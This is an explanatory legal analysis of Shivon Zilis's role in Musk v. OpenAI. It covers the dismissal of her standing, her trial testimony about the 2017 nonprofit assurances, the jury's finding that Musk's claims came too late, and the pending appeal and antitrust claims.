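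The restriction sensibly stops former insiders from suing in a charity's name when their interests have moved elsewhere. Zilis was a good example, since she worked for Musk and her fellow plaintiff xAI competed with OpenAI. But the rule has a drawback in a charity like OpenAI, which has no members other than its directors. Directors who leave because they object to self-dealing lose the right to challenge it in court, unless they have already sued or the Attorney General lets them. The people best placed to sue are then the directors who stayed, some of whom may have approved the transaction.

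OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025) informed the court that the Attorney General had refused relator status to both Zilis and Musk, in a decision served on April 14. Without that status, Zilis had no remaining way to sue under section 5233.

Zilis still had two derivative claims. One accused Altman and Brockman of breaching their fiduciary duties to OpenAI, which include the duty of loyalty, and the other accused Microsoft and OpenAI's for-profit companies of helping them. On May 1, *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motions to Dismiss* (Gonzalez Rogers, 2025) dismissed both for the same lack of standing and did not allow the plaintiffs to rewrite them. Musk's claim for breach of charitable trust survived because the judge had provisionally accepted that a donor could bring it, but Zilis had no such claim.

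Zilis was no longer a plaintiff when Musk and xAI filed their next complaint on May 22. In its motion for summary judgment, OpenAI (2025) identified that complaint as theirs alone. CNN reported that she dropped out at her own request. That may be true, but it doesn't show that she had changed her mind about the lawsuit, since the judge had already dismissed every claim she had brought.

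## What part did her evidence play in the Musk v. OpenAI trial?

When Musk v. OpenAI went to trial in April 2026, Zilis was a witness and no longer a plaintiff. Both sides wanted her evidence because she had carried messages between Musk and the other founders in 2017, when they were arguing over whether OpenAI should stay a nonprofit. But the jury decided the case on whether Musk had sued in time, and most of her testimony had little to do with that.

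### What Musk had to prove

Musk's main claim was for breach of charitable trust. Under California law, he had to show that he meant to create a trust, that he put property into it, and that it had a charitable purpose. He said he gave his $38 million on the condition that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit and its technology would be open source. He also claimed unjust enrichment, arguing that OpenAI had kept the benefit of his money while breaking an implied agreement with him. His third claim was that Microsoft aided and abetted the breach, for which he had to prove that Microsoft actually knew of the breach and gave substantial help.

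Much of the case therefore depended on what the founders had told one another about OpenAI's future, some of it through Zilis.

### The January 2026 order

OpenAI asked for summary judgment to end the case before trial, which a judge grants only if the important facts are not in real dispute. Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused on January 15, 2026 (*Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*, published by FindLaw). A judge deciding such a motion has to view the evidence in the light most favourable to the side opposing it, here Musk, so the order doesn't establish that his account was true.

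The judge quoted two assurances from September 2017 that Zilis relayed to Musk: Brockman wanted to "continue with the non-profit structure," and Altman was "[g]reat with keeping non-profit and continuing to support it." They appear to respond to Musk's ultimatum of September 20, when he threatened to stop funding OpenAI unless the others either left to start something of their own or firmly committed to the nonprofit.

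The messages to Zilis were more damaging to OpenAI when read with Brockman's private notes from that November. He wrote that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie." In California, a promise can be fraudulent if the person making it doesn't intend to keep it. The messages were evidence of a promise, and the notes showed evidence of Brockman's intent. The judge relied on both in letting Musk's fraud claim go forward.

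The assurances would have been most directly useful in proving fraud, but the jury never decided a fraud claim. When it deliberated, only the trust and enrichment claims against OpenAI and the claim against Microsoft remained. The assurances could still help Musk show what everyone had understood about his donations and why he hadn't sued earlier.

The assurances, given in late 2017, also cannot explain why Musk made his earlier donations. OpenAI argued that he had already given most of the money by then. According to the order, he gave just under $10 million, about a quarter of the total, after he resigned in February 2018.

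The judge described Zilis as "an OpenAI board member and Musk employee," but in 2017 she was not yet on the board, which she joined in about 2020. The mistake slightly obscures why her emails were useful to Musk. Brockman and Altman were talking to his employee, and they expected her to pass the message on.

The judge did not rule on whether Zilis's knowledge counted as Musk's. The law often treats what employees learn in their work as known to their employer. If that rule had applied here, OpenAI could have argued that Musk knew everything Zilis learned as a director. The judge wrote that "[t]hose close to Musk received intel on OpenAI's plans," but she didn't name them, and she considered only when Musk himself discovered, or should have discovered, the alleged fraud. The rule would have been a poor fit for Zilis's years on the board, because it generally doesn't cover facts that an employee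 has a duty to someone else to keep secret, and a director has that duty.

The order also left open whether Musk had sued too late, the issue that later decided the case. In its October 2025 motion, OpenAI made that argument against the fraud and enrichment claims. Against the charitable trust claim, it argued instead that Musk lacked standing and that there was no trust to enforce. The judge found that the facts about timing were in dispute for the fraud and enrichment claims and left them for trial.

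### Which side called her

Press accounts differ on which side called Zilis to testify on May 6, but it was almost certainly Musk's. Local News Matters described her direct testimony, then a cross-examination by Sarah Eddy, one of OpenAI's lawyers, and lawyers normally cross-examine witnesses called by the other side. Musk's lawyers were also still presenting their case. They played Helen Toner's video deposition later that day, and their expert on nonprofits was due to testify the next day.

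Eddy got a good deal of evidence from Zilis, who generally accepted the contents of the old documents but offered to "put them in context."

### What she gave Musk

Zilis testified that the other founders remained interested in a for-profit company after the 2017 talks, which supports Musk's complaint that they told him one thing while wanting another. But if she realised this at the time, Musk may well have heard it from her, because she was also reporting their conversations to him. That would help OpenAI's argument that he knew early.

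Zilis's doubts about Altman's candour fitted the closing argument of Musk's lawyer Steven Molo, who told the jury that "the defendants absolutely need you to believe Sam Altman," according to Bloomberg's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI* (2026). She had considered Altman a friend, so her complaints about the ChatGPT release and the Helion deal were harder to dismiss as an old grudge. However, she also has four children with Musk, who was suing Altman.

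Toner was the better witness on this point. She had no such tie to Musk, and she said of her time as a director, "I was used to the board not being informed about things." Neither woman's complaints were about 2017, when Altman supposedly misled Musk, so at most they gave the jury a general reason to distrust Altman.

Zilis later became disillusioned with OpenAI, partly over Microsoft's role in restoring Altman in November 2023. This could have been more useful to Musk's case, because his lawyers used the same events to argue that OpenAI's leaders no longer served its charitable purpose.

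Her testimony also suggests an argument that Musk hadn't seen the problem by 2021. If someone who had sat on the board for about three years saw it only in late 2023, it is easier to believe that Musk, who had left in 2018, missed it too. But Musk had publicly said something similar in September 2020, when he wrote that "OpenAI is essentially captured by Microsoft."

### What she gave OpenAI

Zilis damaged Musk's case most by testifying that she knew of no promise to keep OpenAI a nonprofit or to avoid setting up a for-profit subsidiary. Eddy also questioned her about the evidence that Brockman and Sutskever never agreed to the personal commitments Musk wanted from them in 2017.

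OpenAI's lawyers used this in a wider argument. William Savitt said in The American Lawyer's *Litigators of the Week* (2026) that nobody but Musk testified to false promises made in 2017 and 2018, not even the witnesses Musk had called. In her closing argument, Eddy called Musk "the witness whom no document and no other witness corroborates." Zilis was an obvious person to corroborate him because she was close to him and had carried the messages.

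Eddy overstated the point when she said "no document." The messages to Zilis are documents, and they support Musk's claim that the others told him they wanted to keep the nonprofit. But they don't show that the others promised to keep it, because someone can like the present arrangement without agreeing to keep it forever. So Zilis's answer is consistent with the emails.

Zilis's evidence also covers less than OpenAI might have wanted, because she could not have known first-hand what Musk and Altman had agreed in 2015, before she became an adviser. Musk relied partly on messages from that year. Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026) describes one in which Altman told Musk he was planning a "pure play" nonprofit.

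Her vote for the 2023 Microsoft agreement was also awkward for Musk. He said that this was when the others "stole the charity," yet a director who worked for him had approved it. Her approval makes it harder to believe that the agreement was an obvious betrayal, though it doesn't prove the agreement was lawful, because directors can approve something they shouldn't. Musk's side could answer that Altman kept the board poorly informed, but the complaints from Zilis that reporters described were about ChatGPT and Helion, not the terms of the Microsoft agreement.

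Eddy also questioned her about emails in which Musk considered hiring several OpenAI employees for Tesla. The emails supported OpenAI's defence of "unclean hands," the rule that a court may refuse to help someone whose own misconduct is directly related to the claim. OpenAI argued that Musk had tried to take its staff to build a rival.

Finally, Eddy asked Zilis about the documents showing that Musk knew of the for-profit subsidiary. Of all the evidence she was asked about, this bore most directly on the verdict, but OpenAI didn't need her to prove that Musk knew. According to the January order, Altman sent Musk a draft of the subsidiary's terms on August 31, 2018, and a draft of the public announcement on March 6, 2019. Musk didn't reply to either, but on the day of the announcement he asked Altman to make clear that he had no financial interest in OpenAI's "for-profit arm."

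### The deadline for each claim

Musk filed his federal lawsuit on August 5, 2024, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two years for unjust enrichment. The clock starts when a plaintiff discovers the wrong or has reason to discover it. Counting back from the filing date gives the cutoffs:

| Claim | Filed | Time limit | Too late if Musk knew, or should have known, before |
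|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | August 5, 2024 | Three years | August 5, 2021 |
| Unjust enrichment | August 5, 2024 | Two years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding and abetting, against Microsoft | Probably November 14, 2024 | Three years, if the trust claim's limit applies | November 14, 2021 |

The dates for Microsoft are less certain because Musk added the company to the case later, apparently in the amended complaint that also added Zilis.

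The Zilis messages that mattered most to the dispute over OpenAI's structure all predate the earliest cutoff. The assurances date from September 2017, nearly four years before it, and her question about staying "close and friendly" from February 2018, about three and a half years before it. Her texts about resigning, from February 2023, came after every cutoff, but they concern Musk's new company, not what he knew about OpenAI.

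Although they were old, the 2017 assurances helped Musk on the question of whether he had sued in time, because someone who has just been reassured has less reason to suspect anything. The "close and friendly" exchange helped OpenAI because it suggested that he had arranged to keep getting information from inside the organisation.

Musk's best answer was that knowing about the subsidiary did not mean knowing how much it had taken over. After creating it, OpenAI moved all of the nonprofit's employees and "substantially all" of its intellectual property there. The cap on profits was so high that investors could take more than $250 billion before the nonprofit received what was left. In January, the judge found no evidence that Altman had told Musk about the transfer or the details of the cap. Musk said he understood the full picture only when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became known,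 in late 2022 or early 2023, and either date would have met both deadlines.

Zilis's evidence could have mattered most on whether Musk sued too late. She joined the board in about 2020, at least seven months before the August 2021 cutoff, and was well placed to learn what Altman had not told Musk. If she had passed it on, Musk's explanation for suing late would have failed. Her denial that she discussed her OpenAI work with him in those years therefore helped him on the details, but not on the existence of the for-profit, which he had known about since 2018 or 2019.

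### The verdict

On May 18, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late. Berg (2026) reported in *OpenAI, Musk OK With Bifurcated Trial And Advisory Jury* that the parties had accepted an advisory jury in April, so the judge could have disagreed with the finding. She adopted it at once, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, and also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

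According to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals 134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a calendar technicality* (2026), the jurors answered only the questions about timing. They did not decide whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, whether Altman and Brockman had breached it, or whether Musk had unclean hands. Zilis's answers about promises, candour, the Microsoft vote and recruitment for Tesla mostly concerned questions the jury never reached.

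The jury agreed only that Musk's claims were late. Eddy overstated the verdict when she told The American Lawyer that the jury had agreed with an argument that the claims were both late and without merit. A FindLaw article also overstated it by reporting that the jury had concluded Musk knew before 2021. The cutoff for the trust claim was in August 2021, and the jury could have found that claim late if Musk merely should have known by then.

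Zilis probably had little influence on the jurors, but this is an inference because they gave no reasons. They could have reached the same result without believing her, from Altman's messages to Musk or from Musk's 2020 post about Microsoft. Microsoft's lawyer, Russell Cohen, ended his closing argument by telling them to remember that post. The defence also argued that OpenAI had spent the donations years before the deadline, which didn't depend on believing Zilis either.

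Her testimony may have had more effect on how the jurors saw Musk. To find that he sued too late, they had to reject his account of when he understood what had happened. She was a witness from his own side who regularly brought him news of OpenAI and knew of no promise, so her testimony would not have made that account easier to believe. But his own messages were stronger evidence against him.

### The appeal and the remaining claims

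Musk called the verdict a "calendar technicality" and said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court. The appeal will be hard to win, because appeals courts rarely overturn a trial court's findings of fact. Law professor Carl Tobias called the verdict "a very fact-based decision" in Gulf News' *Case adds to recent legal setbacks and settlements for mega-billionaire*. Musk would have a better chance if he could show that the judge made a legal mistake, for example in explaining to the jury when the time limit for suing begins.

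An appeal also faced a procedural obstacle, because a losing party can normally appeal only once the trial court has finished the whole case. The judge had split this one into two phases in April 2025, and the trial covered the first. The second includes claims by Musk and xAI that OpenAI and Microsoft broke antitrust law, along with claims of unfair competition and false advertising. OpenAI has counterclaims for unfair competition and interfering with its business.

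By May 22, Musk had asked the judge for permission to appeal before the second phase ended, and OpenAI had opposed the request. OpenAI had also asked the judge to dismiss Musk's remaining claims. The judge had already refused to dismiss OpenAI's counterclaims.

On July 10, Swift and Wilts (2026) reported in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss* that Musk had won an order that could lead the court to consider his antitrust claims. They doubted that the claims would get far, partly because the judge seemed sceptical. Musk alleges that the two companies have suppressed competition, but after the verdict the judge said that "there is a lot of competition in this particular industry" (Swift, 2026).

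On the day of the verdict, the judge promised a short written ruling. It could show whether she gave Zilis's evidence any weight, but the press does not seem to have described its contents. As of early December 2026, there also seem to be no reports of a final judgment in the whole case or a decision by the Ninth Circuit. If the antitrust claims go to trial, either side could call Zilis again, since she voted for two of the agreements that underlie OpenAI's alliance with Microsoft.
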